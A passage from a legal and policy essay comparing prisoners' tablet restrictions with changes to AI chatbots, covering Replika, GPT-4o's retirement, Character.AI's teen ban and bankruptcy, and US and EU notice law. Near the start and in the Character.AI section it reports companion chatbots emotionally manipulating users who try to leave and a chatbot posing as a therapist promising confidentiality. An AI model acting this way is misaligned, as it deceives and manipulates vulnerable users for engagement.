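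Companies can also make leaving harder on purpose. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) describes an audit of five major companion apps, all of which used emotional manipulation when people tried to end a conversation. One chatbot replied, "I exist solely for you, remember?" These tactics kept people talking longer. A company that uses them weakens its own argument that unhappy users can simply leave.

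### Replika in 2023

The Replika app gives each user an AI companion, which about half of its users treated as a romantic partner. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The company strengthened its age checks. It also removed erotic role-play, a paid feature, worldwide without telling users first. Companions that used to flirt now replied "let's change the subject". The order was meant to protect children, but most of the people who lost the feature were presumably adults outside Italy.

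De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. Posts that software classified as negative in tone rose from about 23 a day before the change to 141 a day after it. People were posting far more, so the share of negative posts rose less steeply, from about a quarter to 38%. There was no similar shift in the same weeks of 2022, or after another Replika update that June.

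Posts containing terms linked to mental health problems rose from 4 (0.13%) to 63 (0.65%). The numbers are small and the word list was imprecise. When the researchers read 100 posts that seemed to concern serious mental health effects, only 34 explicitly mentioned such struggles, but 32 of those 34 blamed changes to the companion. Forum moderators were worried enough to post links to suicide prevention hotlines.

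Users had some leverage because they were paying customers. Posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321, and seven weeks after the removal the company let people who had joined before February restore their old companions.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether this kind of remedy helps by asking 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. Some imagined that the companion had turned cold and others that nothing had changed, and half of each group read that they could return to the earlier version. When the companion had turned cold, the option to return reduced average mourning from 51 to 39 on a 100-point scale. When nothing had changed, the option raised average mourning from 8 to 16, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden change. Participants only imagined the loss, so this is weaker evidence than the forum posts of what people actually go through, but the random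 assignment makes it much clearer that the option itself caused the difference.

### GPT-4o in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. People protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company brought the model back as an option. On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it did so on 13 February, this time giving users 15 days' notice.

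*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examines 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the protest. Two researchers read and coded every post. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion. One person, who had named the chatbot Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." In 13% of posts, people described relying on the model for work or other practical tasks, and some posts did both.

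Lai uses Hirschman's terms to explain why people protested instead of leaving. They believed their companion existed only inside GPT-4o, so a rival's chatbot could not replace it. The language of the posts fits this account fairly well. Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7% also used language about rights or consent, compared with 14.9% of the others. Among posts with strongly coercive words such as "forced", 16 of 31 did. But the 1,482 posts came from only 381 accounts, and a hashtag sample captures people who protested while missing anyone who quietly cancelled and moved to another chatbot.

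A larger study has the same limitation. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts from August 2025 to March 2026 and classified them with GPT-4o mini, another OpenAI model. Among the 27,560 posts that made a specific demand, 46% wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility and 42% wanted access to GPT-4o. About 12% asked for fair transition arrangements, such as longer notice or an adequate replacement, and only 1% asked for compensation or similar redress. The percentages are provisional because Wu had checked only part of the classification, with one human coder reviewing 200 posts.

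Posting peaked around the retirement in February, but OpenAI went ahead anyway, even though less protest had worked in August. The decision was OpenAI's, and it may have judged that six extra months had given people enough time to adjust, or that few customers would cancel.

OpenAI presented GPT-5 mainly as a better model, but it also reported that GPT-5 produced less unhealthy emotional reliance than GPT-4o. That is an argument for the change as a way to protect users. The background section of *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites another researcher's related worry that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. If so, how strongly users protest is a poor guide to whether the model is good for them, though they can still reasonably ask for notice.

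Most ChatGPT users were probably less dependent than the protesters. According to De Freitas, ChatGPT users in one survey felt less close to it than to any of the people they were asked about, while Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. People also expressed a stronger sense of loss after Replika's change than after the launch of GPT-5.

### Character.AI in 2025 and 2026

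Character.AI lets people talk to millions of user-created characters, and many of its users were teenagers. In October 2025, under legal and regulatory pressure after the suicide of a 14-year-old user, it announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by late November. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company first limited them to two hours a day. The company gave these users several weeks' warning even though the restriction was meant to protect them.

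Poonsiriwong and colleagues call the ban much needed, but report that several users described it as "absolute hell". Some people in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' reliance on companion chatbots, supported stronger protection but opposed a total ban. They pointed out that many teenagers used the apps for comfort and creative writing, and one recommended sensible limits and a block on sexual material.

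None of this shows whether the ban prevented more harm than it caused. The ban was also easy to evade. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) notes that young people could sign up with a false age, so the ban may have most affected teenagers who gave their real age.

A year later, in October 2026, the company filed for bankruptcy and put its app and user data up for sale. Forty-two state attorneys general objected. They counted more than 21 million American accounts with chat histories, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors (Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). They also complained that the company had promised never to sell the data (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say*). According to a court filing quoted in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*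 (Bryan Jones, 2026), one of the company's chatbots, posing as a therapist, had told testers that whatever they shared would stay "just between you and me".

The winning bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, offered more than $32 million for the platform. Its acquisition vehicle dates only from 13 November. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company said that the buyer would keep the service running and that existing users would keep their characters and chat histories. The company said it would not transfer the accounts or data of under-18s. The court will consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

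Adult users are better off than most prisoners whose tablets changed vendor, since their files should move with them and they can leave if they distrust the buyer. Excluding minors protects their privacy, but they may lose whatever they had saved, and the company did not say in its announcement whether they could download it first. Adults have no assurance that the new owner will keep the old rules. A promise to give notice of changes would protect users more if it also bound a buyer.

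### Thirty changes compared

Do and colleagues looked for a wider pattern by searching news reports and company announcements for changes that disrupted people's relationships with an AI. They found 30 such changes on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. Companies did not give adequate notice of 20 of them, even by a lenient standard that counted a week's warning that the companion app Soulmate would close as adequate. In 22 of the 30 cases, the company offered no practical help, such as a way to export conversations, keep the old model for a while or get a refund.

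Five of the changes narrowed what people could say to the AI or what it could say back. These most resemble changes to a usage policy, and companies gave adequate notice of none of them. Users of another app, Chai, discovered some new limits only when they ran into them during a conversation, much as prisoners discover that a tablet function has gone. But the researchers generally included a change only if it had provoked complaints or ended access, so well-handled changes are probably under-represented.

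For 19 of the events, Do and colleagues also analysed about 7.1 million posts and comments on Reddit. They used an interrupted time series, which extends the trend from before an event and compares it with what happened next. For each event, they modelled the previous 90 days, then estimated the immediate jump and any change in the trend over the following two weeks. They used forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to adjust for unrelated shifts in mood.

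Immediately after an average event, the odds that a post contained suicidal language rose by an estimated 11.5%, with a plausible range from a 1% fall to a 25% rise. If 2% of posts had contained such language before, about 2.2% would afterwards. The estimated rise in the odds was 10% for anxiety and 6% for stress. Software classified the posts by their wording, so these are not diagnoses. People who post in such forums are also probably more attached than other users.

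The type of change seemed to matter. After adjusting for notice, support and users' vulnerability, the odds of suicidal language were about 46% higher following changes that removed something people used to sustain the relationship than following other changes. The odds of language expressing loneliness were 49% higher when companies gave no practical help.

Do and colleagues found no clear difference in people's immediate reactions to changes with and without adequate warning, although depressive language grew somewhat faster after changes without it. With only 19 events, they could easily have missed a real benefit. They also cite an experiment in which warning people before an AI interaction ended reduced their sense of loss, especially among those most attached. The evidence for giving people something they can use is stronger than the evidence for notice alone. For example, Inflection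 let users of its chatbot Pi export their conversations when the company turned to business products. The maker of Moxie, a robot for young children, released software intended to preserve the robot's basic functions after the company closed.

A real choice can also help users, such as a working button that restores the old version rather than a vague hope that the company will relent. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that people who ended the relationship themselves showed more closure, while those who believed a company's change might be reversible could get stuck trying to fix their companion.

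### Testing the comparison point by point

The biggest difference between prisoners and AI users is coercion. The law confines a prisoner, and a state department then chooses the only vendor, whereas nobody forces an adult to subscribe to ChatGPT or Replika. But children have to attend school, and people who need public money have to deal with the agency that pays it. When a school or agency makes an AI tool compulsory, the user's position is much closer to a prisoner's, although they can still go home and are free to complain to anyone.

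AI companies also have much less monopoly power than prison tablet vendors. Prison contracts can exclude rivals for years, while a chatbot user can choose from several good providers, and the price of a given level of ability is falling fast. A user attached to a chatbot may feel that no other company can supply the same companion. This makes switching hard, though the provider could make it easier by letting people take their history elsewhere. A school's or clinic's contract is more like the prison case, because one official's choice can bind thousands of people.

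Prisoners and their families pay a vendor that somebody else chose, while users of AI companions pay a company they chose themselves. That probably helps explain why Replika gave way to its existing customers. Pupils and claimants usually pay nothing, so they don't lose money when a rule changes, but they also have no payment to withhold.

AI providers sometimes have a better security case than prisons for acting quickly and saying little. A method of getting past a filter on biological weapons could spread around the world in hours, while a way of hacking a prison tablet is useful mostly to people who have that tablet. However, "safety" can be a broad label. Half of the 30 changes that Do and colleagues collected had safety or regulatory reasons, a category that included copyright claims and app-store rules. One platform, Janitor AI, lost access to a model because of the model supplier's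 terms. A copyright dispute seldom requires as much speed or secrecy as a weapons threat.

The federal prison contract covers about 153,000 people, whereas Character.AI alone had around 20 million monthly users, and this difference in scale has mixed effects. A large provider can notify everyone for almost nothing per person, but explaining each blocked message individually could be expensive and would help people probe its filters. Users are also more likely to be heard when there are many of them. The #keep4o posts had more than 58 million views, and prisoners can't post under a hashtag from their tablets. A dozen pupils who lose a function at one school may find it nearly as hard as prisoners do to be heard.

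Finally, a restriction may serve the user, the institution or both. A prison usually restricts tablets to protect staff, victims or order. Character.AI restricted teenagers for their own safety, while also facing lawsuits. Protecting users can justify restricting them before they agree to it, and sometimes before they know about it. The loss can still hurt, and a company that acts for its users' welfare has an extra reason to help them through the change.

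### Whether prisons are too unusual to be a precedent

There is a good case against comparing AI users with prisoners. Prisons exist to take away choices, and officials control prisoners' post, visits and daily movements as well as their tablets. The secrecy and abrupt changes might therefore have more to do with the habits of prisons and the public's lack of sympathy for prisoners than with the absence of competition. AI companies want people to like their products. Anthropic and OpenAI have recently given about a month's notice of changes to their usage policies, even for customers who could leave. A rule designed around the worst-treated users in the country could burden these companies for little benefit, and might delay restrictions that protect people.

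This argument refutes any claim that AI providers will behave like prison vendors. It is weaker against the narrower claim that prisons show what unchecked discretion can do once people can't leave. Prison vendors are ordinary companies. Both Securus and Anthropic have used clauses that allow changes without notice, and under such a clause a captive user can lose years of messages.

Prison culture also can't explain why Ohio's prisoners reportedly kept most of their files through a change of vendor while Tennessee's allege they lost theirs. Neither group could leave, so the difference seems to have come from what officials demanded and what the vendor had agreed to do, and prisoners had no control over either.

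The companion apps provide some evidence from outside prison. Replika's users were free adults in a competitive market, and the company still removed an important feature without warning. It reversed the decision for existing customers within two months, much faster than most prisoners have obtained a remedy. Hirschman would have expected the quicker reversal, since many customers could threaten to stop paying.

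The prison precedent is therefore strongest for people whose AI tool comes from an institution they have to deal with, and weak for ordinary subscribers. If a benefits agency's chatbot stops explaining how to appeal, a claimant can't take the claim to a competing agency, and may not know the chatbot ever explained it.

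## What the law requires when terms or restrictions change

Most captive users in the United States have few legal rights to advance notice of a new restriction. The Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that a benefits agency must give people notice and a chance to object before it cuts off their welfare payments, but that ruling doesn't protect access to a chatbot that explains how to appeal. Prison departments can make many tablet rules without consulting anyone. Contract law can free people from terms they never saw, but it seldom requires a company to keep a function running. Consumers in the European Union have firmer rights, while the newest American laws on AI models deal mainly with catastrophes.

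### Public rulemaking and its exemptions

A federal agency normally has to go through notice-and-comment rulemaking before it makes a binding rule. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the agency publishes its proposal, invites public comments, and explains its choices when it issues the final text. It then usually waits at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. A court can strike down a rule that is "arbitrary and capricious", or send it back if the agency gave inadequate reasons.

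Shay (2010) explains in *Ad Law Incarcerated* that the Bureau of Prisons, like other federal agencies, has to make its regulations this way. The procedure is of some use to prisoners because it gives them a proposed text to object to. In February 2024, the bureau proposed rules that would have effectively ended federal prisoners' access to social media. Poppe reports in *Silence for the Sake of "Security"* that incarcerated journalists objected.

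But the bureau can make many decisions without inviting comments. The act exempts policy statements and interpretations of existing rules, and the bureau puts much of its detailed policy into "program statements" and supplements for individual prisons. In theory these documents are not binding, but prisoners often argue in court that one of them is really a binding rule. Shay cites several such cases that the prisoners lost. The act also exempts contracts, which probably explains why the bureau could arrange tablets for all its prisoners through a request for bids instead of a proposed rule.

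An agency can also skip the procedure for "good cause". The bureau did this in *Inmate Communication With News Media* (2010), when it removed restrictions on prisoners' published writing after losing in court. It reasoned that it was impracticable to invite comments on the result of a court order. In *Inmate Legal Activities* (2024), it put new procedures for lawyers' visits into effect on 7 February and accepted comments until 8 April. An agency could make an emergency change to a tablet in the same way.

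Most prisoners are in state prisons, where the rules vary by state. Shay surveyed every state's administrative procedure act in 2009. In about 17 jurisdictions, the corrections department had to use notice and comment for at least its most formal rules. Another 28 expressly exempted some or all rules affecting prisoners, and courts in about half a dozen more had read a general exemption to cover such rules. Many of these exemptions go back to model acts that legal experts drafted for the states. The 1981 version excluded rules "concerning only inmates of a correctional or detention facility".

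McFeely (2022) examines the assumption behind such exemptions, that prisoners are not part of "the public". New York's highest court rejected it in *Jones v. Smith* (1985), holding that prisoners were the members of the general public whom the prison rules affected. In *Massey* (2005), Maryland's highest court required public rulemaking for disciplinary rules, because they affect fundamental rights, but not for the many rules about daily life, such as those on phone calls, mail and visits. Most tablet rules would be exempt under that decision. A Connecticut court went further towards exemption in *Pierce v. Lantz* (2009), holding that neither the censorship of CDs with parental advisory stickers nor the mark-up on goods in the prison shop was a "rule" that needed public comment.

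Shay's list of states with exemptions included Tennessee, Virginia, Missouri, Washington and Idaho, though some may have changed their laws since. Idaho exempted its corrections department from the state act altogether, so the act did not require the department to send prisoners its numbered memos about the new tablets. New Jersey's department had to use notice and comment, but Shakeil Price still waited more than a year to learn what streaming would cost. Requiring a department to consult people about regulations does little to help them when a change is made through a vendor's contract.

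### California's ban on underground regulations

California gives prisoners more legal options. State agencies there may not enforce a guideline, manual or instruction that amounts to a regulation unless they have adopted it through the public procedure. Lawyers call a rule that breaks this ban an underground regulation. Anyone, including a prisoner, can ask the state's Office of Administrative Law to decide whether a policy is one, and can also challenge the policy in court.

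If the corrections department sent every warden a memo ordering them to disable video calls on Sundays, a prisoner could argue that the memo was a statewide rule that the department had to propose publicly. If one warden made the same decision for one prison, that argument would probably fail, because California exempts local rules that apply to a single institution. The exemption also covers the calling hours that the department has left to each prison. Shay cites research suggesting that the department may overuse the exemption, which confuses people who move between prisons with different rules.

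The public procedure also lets outsiders challenge a badly drafted notice. When the department revised its mail rules in 2023, LSPC objected that the notice mentioned only prisoners, although one change affected people on parole, and asked the Office of Administrative Law to reject that part of the rule. A state that exempts its prisons from this procedure might not have published a notice at all.

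### What the Constitution adds

If a rule limits prisoners' constitutional rights, they can challenge it in federal court however the department made it. The usual standard comes from *Turner v. Safley* (1987), a case about Missouri prisons. The Supreme Court held that a prison rule is valid if it is "reasonably related to legitimate penological interests", a phrase that California has partly copied into its tablet regulation. Courts consider four points:

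- whether the rule has a rational connection to a legitimate aim, such as security
- whether prisoners have other ways to exercise the right
- how accommodating the right would affect staff, other prisoners and the prison's resources
- whether an easy alternative would serve the prison's aim at little cost

In *Turner*, the Court struck down a near-total ban on prisoners marrying but upheld a restriction on letters between prisoners. Shay found that the Court did not strike down another prison regulation under this test in the following two decades.

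The Court deferred to prison officials because running a prison is very hard and they have expertise that judges lack. Those are good reasons to hesitate before overruling a warden, but the test applies the same way however a rule was made. Shay describes a case in which a federal appeals court used it to uphold a jail's "policy" of housing gay men in single cells. The policy was the decision of a sergeant who had reportedly told the prisoner "what I say goes". Shay would prefer all important prison rules to go through notice and comment. Failing that, Shay wants judges to look harder at rules that skipped it. A department could then still act quickly, but it would have more to prove if someone sued.

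Prisoners have a clearer right to learn that staff have stopped a particular letter. In *Procunier v. Martinez* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down California rules allowing staff to censor letters that "unduly complain" or "magnify grievances". It also approved three safeguards: staff must tell prisoners when they reject a letter to or from them, the letter's author must have a reasonable chance to protest, and a different official must consider the protest. In *Thornburgh v. Abbott* (1989), the Court replaced the strict *Martinez* test for incoming mail with the more lenient one from *Turner*. Lower courts have generally kept the safeguards.

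The former prisoners in Washington described waiting for replies to messages that had never left the prison, which is the situation *Martinez* was meant to prevent. Securus's old messaging terms promised notice to an outside sender but not to a prisoner whose reply staff withheld, so they would also fall short if the *Martinez* safeguards apply to paid e-messages. The reasoning seems to carry over easily, since an e-message serves the same purpose as a letter, but the Supreme Court has not ruled on the point. The safeguards also help only after staff have rejected a message, and they do not require a prison to announce that its standards have changed.

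### Tablets in court

Courts have been reluctant to recognise a right to a device or an electronic service. In *Grayson v. Federal Bureau of Prisons* (2012), for example, a federal trial court held that prisoners have no First Amendment right to email. Under *Sandin v. Conner* (1995), a prisoner generally has a right to a hearing over new restrictions only if they lengthen the sentence or impose an "atypical and significant hardship" compared with ordinary prison life, which losing a tablet for a month rarely does.

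These decisions make more sense when prisoners can still write letters, use a wall phone and visit a library. The second point in *Turner* is whether people have another way to exercise the right. Officials should find this harder to show as prisons move mail, medical requests and legal research onto tablets. A court that considers only whether a tablet is a privilege could miss this.

Claims about lost purchases may have a better chance, because the Constitution protects property as well as speech. Under *Hudson v. Palmer* (1984), if an officer takes a prisoner's property without authority, the prisoner usually has no due process claim as long as the state offers an adequate remedy afterwards. The Court reasoned that a state can't hold a hearing before a theft it doesn't know is coming. The women suing in Tennessee can answer that argument, because a department that plans to collect every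 tablet in a prison can give notice and hear objections first. They still have to show that songs and messages held under a limited licence are property. Florida's settlement over lost music did not resolve that question for other states.

The Prison Litigation Reform Act of 1996 also requires prisoners to complete the prison's own grievance process before suing in federal court. In *Woodford v. Ngo* (2006), the Supreme Court held that a grievance filed too late does not meet this requirement, so prisoners who miss a deadline can permanently lose a good claim. Where prisoners file grievances on a tablet, a department that removes the tablet may make that deadline harder to meet. Prisoners can respond by citing *Ross v. Blake* (2016), in which the Court held that they need only use procedures that are actually available to them.

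*Prison Administrative Law* (2024) argues that lawyers' focus on constitutional minimums has led them to overlook that prisons are administrative agencies with vast delegated powers. Tablets are a good example, because a department could change their prices and functions every few weeks without explanation and still not violate anyone's constitutional rights.

### Consumer law stops at the prison gate

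Someone outside prison who feels cheated by a phone company can turn to consumer protection law. Prisoners are consumers too, since they have to buy phone calls, soap and medicine, as Bertram points out in *The law is supposed to protect consumers from exploitation* (2019). But the law professor Aaron Littman argues that American prisons exist in a "deregulatory state of exception", where ordinary rules on labour, public health and consumer protection go largely unenforced. The Regulatory Review's *When Law Stops at the Prison Gate* (2026) summarises his argument.

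Raher (2020), in *The Company Store and the Literally Captive Market*, looked for consumer laws that prisoners and their families could use against prison retailers. Raher found the protections "scattered and often illusory", largely because the companies' terms forced customers into arbitration, where a private decision-maker replaces the court, and barred them from suing as a group. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the Supreme Court upheld terms that ban group claims.

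*HRDC comments to Consumer Financial Protection Bureau re Arbitration Agreements* (Human Rights Defense Center, 2016) reproduces JPay's terms for sending money to prisoners as they stood in March 2016. Three arbitrators would hear each dispute in Miami, and the loser could have to pay both sides' legal fees. Few people would take that risk over a fee of a few dollars. The terms also barred group claims, which might have let people with the same complaint share the cost of a lawyer. JPay could amend the terms at any time, with immediate effect, by posting a new version.

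Families had little choice but to accept. The centre, which campaigns for prisoners' rights, noted that JPay was the only way to send money to people in Florida's prisons, who received more than $109 million through it in 2015. It asked the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to void such arbitration clauses in prisons and jails. In 2017 the bureau issued a rule that would have stopped many financial companies from blocking group lawsuits, but Congress repealed it before companies had to comply.

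### When a posted change binds a user

Both sides must agree to a contract and to any change in it. Companies get around this by writing into the original contract that they may revise it and that continued use counts as acceptance. Whether that works depends largely on whether the customer had fair notice of the revision.

The leading case is *Douglas v. Talk America*, which the federal appeals court for the western states decided in July 2007. Joe Douglas bought long-distance phone service from AOL, which then sold that business to Talk America. The new owner posted revised terms on its website, adding charges, an arbitration clause and a ban on group lawsuits. Douglas used the service for four years without learning of the changes, then sued over the charges. Talk America asked the trial court to send the case to arbitration under the revised terms, and the court agreed.

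The appeals court reversed that decision. It held that customers have no duty to keep checking a website for changes to their contract. Goldman notes in *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Contract Amendment Without Notice* that Douglas had not returned to the website, and would have had no reason to reread the agreement there if he had. According to Stanford CIS (2007), the judges believed theirs was the first federal appeals court to consider a change that a company had announced only by posting it. The same court used similar reasoning in *Jackson v. Amazon* (2023), when Amazon could not show that it had properly notified a delivery driver of new terms.

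A prisoner has a stronger argument than Douglas, who could have opened the website. The clause in Securus's older terms that treated continued use of its website as consent would be very hard to enforce against someone with no internet access. But *Douglas* does not bind courts in other regions, and a company can usually satisfy it with a clear email or a message that users must acknowledge. The message that Michelle Shoemaker couldn't finish reading at a kiosk might or might not be enough.

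Even a user who shows that a new term doesn't bind them may gain little. The old contract stays in force, and it often lets the company end the service or remove a feature whenever it likes. Douglas could resist new charges and an arbitration clause, but someone who wants an AI model to keep answering legal questions needs a promise that it will, and providers rarely make one. Providers also don't need a court to enforce a usage policy, because they can block the request or close the account.

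### The Federal Trade Commission and quiet changes

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies even when individual customers can't. Its main power, in section 5 of the FTC Act, is to stop "unfair or deceptive" business practices. In February 2024, its blog post *AI (and other) Companies* (2024) warned AI companies that they might break this law if they quietly changed their terms of service. The post was about personal data, not usage policies. Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC warns quietly changing privacy policies may be an unfair or deceptive* (2024) quotes the post's central warning that a company might break the law if it began sharing customers' data or using it to train AI, and told customers only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms.

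Under President Trump, the agency has since removed many older posts about AI. Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan's Thoughts on AI* reports that it deleted more than 300 posts in March 2025, most of them from Lina Khan's time as chair. Later removals included "AI and the Risk of Consumer Harm", according to Common Dreams' *Trump FTC Deletes Lina Khan-Era Blog Posts*. The warning about quiet changes seems to have stayed up, since the FTC's blog still listed it in May 2026. The post was never a binding rule. Its force comes from section 5, which would still apply if the post were removed.

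In 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement that is more relevant to hidden restrictions, and took comments until 31 July. It suggested that AI companies may be deceiving customers if they distort a model's answers to serve undisclosed ideological aims. According to Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, a company could comply by disclosing such a design clearly, prominently and persistently. The law firm Spencer Fane says that blocking illegal content and preventing cyberattacks would raise no problem.

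The proposal also has a political purpose, as the FTC aimed it partly at state laws such as Colorado's, which it says force companies to alter their models' answers. But its basic idea, that a model can mislead people if its makers have secretly steered it, could apply to many restrictions unrelated to ideology. If a company sells a chatbot as a general legal assistant and then quietly stops it from assessing cases, the company risks deceiving new customers even if it has a good reason for the change.

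### European duties on notice and reasons

Seven laws in Europe and the United States could affect how an AI company publishes or changes its restrictions. Their requirements differ widely.

| Law | Who must comply | What they must publish or disclose | Notice of a change | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, article 14 | Online intermediaries, such as platforms and search engines | Restrictions on users' content, and how the service enforces them | Must tell users of significant changes, with no minimum period | Fully applicable since February 2024 |
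| EU Digital Content Directive, article 19 | Businesses that supply digital services to consumers | What will change, when, and any right to cancel | "Reasonably in advance" if the change harms use in more than a minor way | Covers contracts made since January 2022 |
| EU platform-to-business regulation, article 3 | Marketplaces, app stores and similar services | Proposed changes to terms, sent to business users | At least 15 days | Applied from July 2020; European Commission proposed repeal in November 2025 |
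| EU AI Act, article 53 | Providers of general-purpose AI models | Technical documentation, including the usage policy, for companies building on the model and for regulators on request | None, but documents must stay up to date | Duties began in August 2025, Commission enforcement in August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | Safety framework (largest developers only) and a report on each new model | None; reasons for a changed framework within 30 days | In force since January 2026 |
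| California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | That the chatbot is an AI, and how it responds to suicidal users | None | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers of the most powerful models | Much the same as SB 53, plus registration for the largest | None | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Article 14 of the Digital Services Act requires a covered service to describe its restrictions on users, including any automated moderation, in plain language and to apply them objectively and proportionately. A service aimed mainly at minors must explain them in a way that minors can understand. Under article 17, a service that hosts users' content must also give reasons when it removes content or suspends an account for breaking its terms.

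These duties would meet much of what captive users need, but they may not apply to a stand-alone chatbot. The act regulates companies that transmit, store or search for information that other people supply, and a chatbot mostly produces its own. Character.AI fits the definition more easily because its users publish characters for others to talk to. ChatGPT's search function also fits more easily. OpenAI reported that the function had about 120 million monthly users in the European Union in late 2025, far above the 45 million at which the European Commission can designate a search engine for stricter duties.

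The Digital Content Directive is probably the most useful of the seven for an ordinary subscriber. A business needs a valid reason, stated in the contract, to change a digital service beyond what is necessary to keep it as promised. It must tell the consumer about the change and may not charge extra for it. If the change makes the service noticeably worse, the business must explain it in advance by email or another form the consumer can keep. The consumer then has 30 days to cancel without penalty.

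For example, a German who subscribed to Replika in 2022 would have had a strong complaint when the company removed erotic role-play without warning the following February. Even if the company had a valid reason for the change, it would have owed the subscriber an explanation beforehand and a chance to cancel. The right to cancel does not apply if the business lets the consumer keep the unchanged version at no extra cost. The directive therefore gives companies a reason to keep an old version available, which also reduced people's distress in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment.

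However, the directive protects consumers, and a pupil whose school bought the chatbot doesn't count as a consumer under it. Its main remedy is to leave the service, which doesn't help someone who has no alternative.

Of the four European laws, only the platform-to-business regulation sets a fixed notice period. A marketplace or app store must give the businesses that sell through it at least 15 days' notice of new terms, and longer if they need more time to adapt their products. Terms imposed without notice are void. The platform may act sooner if the law requires it to, or if there is an unforeseen and imminent danger from fraud, malware, spam, a data breach or another cybersecurity risk. Companies have worked under these rules for years. The regulation would not normally apply when a company buys access to an AI model to build its own product, because the provider isn't putting that company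 in touch with customers, but it might cover an app store inside a chatbot.

The AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to produce documentation that includes the usage policy. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts California's public reports with European disclosures made directly to regulators. That contrast leaves out companies that build products on a model, which also have a right to documentation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a voluntary code under which providers keep earlier versions of the documents for ten years after a model's release. European regulators may therefore be able to consult old usage policies that users have no right to see.

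### American laws on frontier models and companions

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to frontier models, which both states define as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A handful of companies make them. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties and must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

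*California SB 53* (2025) defines "catastrophic" narrowly, by reference to incidents such as an AI-assisted weapons attack that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A chatbot that stops helping people with their appeals falls far below that threshold.

California requires a large developer to review its framework every year. Under section 22757.12 of the state's Business and Professions Code, a developer that makes a "material modification" must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days after the change, but need not give advance notice. DLA Piper (2025) observes that the legislature did not define a material modification, which leaves developers to judge which edits need explaining. Still, they must give a reason for material changes, which American law rarely requires for changes to a usage policy.

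SB 53's one provision on user restrictions requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, and the report must include "generally applicable restrictions or conditions" on use. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that this duty covers smaller frontier developers too. The report gives readers a dated record of the rules at release, but a provider that later tightens its usage policy without changing the model does not have to issue a new one. Someone could argue that retraining a model to refuse more questions is a substantial modification, though probably not if the provider has only adjusted a separate filter. Because the report covers only "generally applicable" restrictions, it also seems that developers don't have to disclose exceptions for particular customers, such as intelligence agencies.

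New York's legislature replaced the version of the RAISE Act it first passed. The replacement, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, is much closer in text to California's law. Large developers must register by 1 January 2027, when the law takes effect, and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November. Users can't sue under the act, as the insurance publisher IRMI explains.

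Illinois has passed a third such law, which takes effect in 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. These laws may not last in their present form. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft Senate bill would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models.

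SB 243 is much closer to everyday use. It covers companion chatbots, meaning systems that can meet a person's social needs through humanlike conversation. Operators must make clear that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must also have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts and publish its details online. When they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours that they are talking to an AI and should take a break. They must also take steps to prevent sexually explicit images for these users. Someone harmed by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

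None of this would have required Character.AI to warn teenagers before it ended open-ended chat. The legislature was trying to protect users from harmful responses from a companion chatbot, and did not address how they would cope if the chatbot changed or disappeared.

### Who would protect a prisoner using a chatbot

CJ Jones's father and other Missouri prisoners who use Nova can't rely on European law, and SB 243 was written for users in California. If Nova runs on a model from one of the largest AI companies, California requires that company to publish its general restrictions when it releases the model. Prisoners in Missouri can't open the web page that lists those restrictions, and they couldn't sue under SB 53 or the RAISE Act if the company broke the rules.

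The Missouri Department of Corrections could probably block Nova without any public process. The state's definition of a rule excludes statements "concerning only inmates" of its prisons, and in 2009 the Missouri Supreme Court read that exemption broadly enough to cover the state's execution procedure. A prisoner could still challenge the block under *Turner*, but the department would need only a reasonable security explanation and could point out that the prisoner still had letters, phone calls and the law library.

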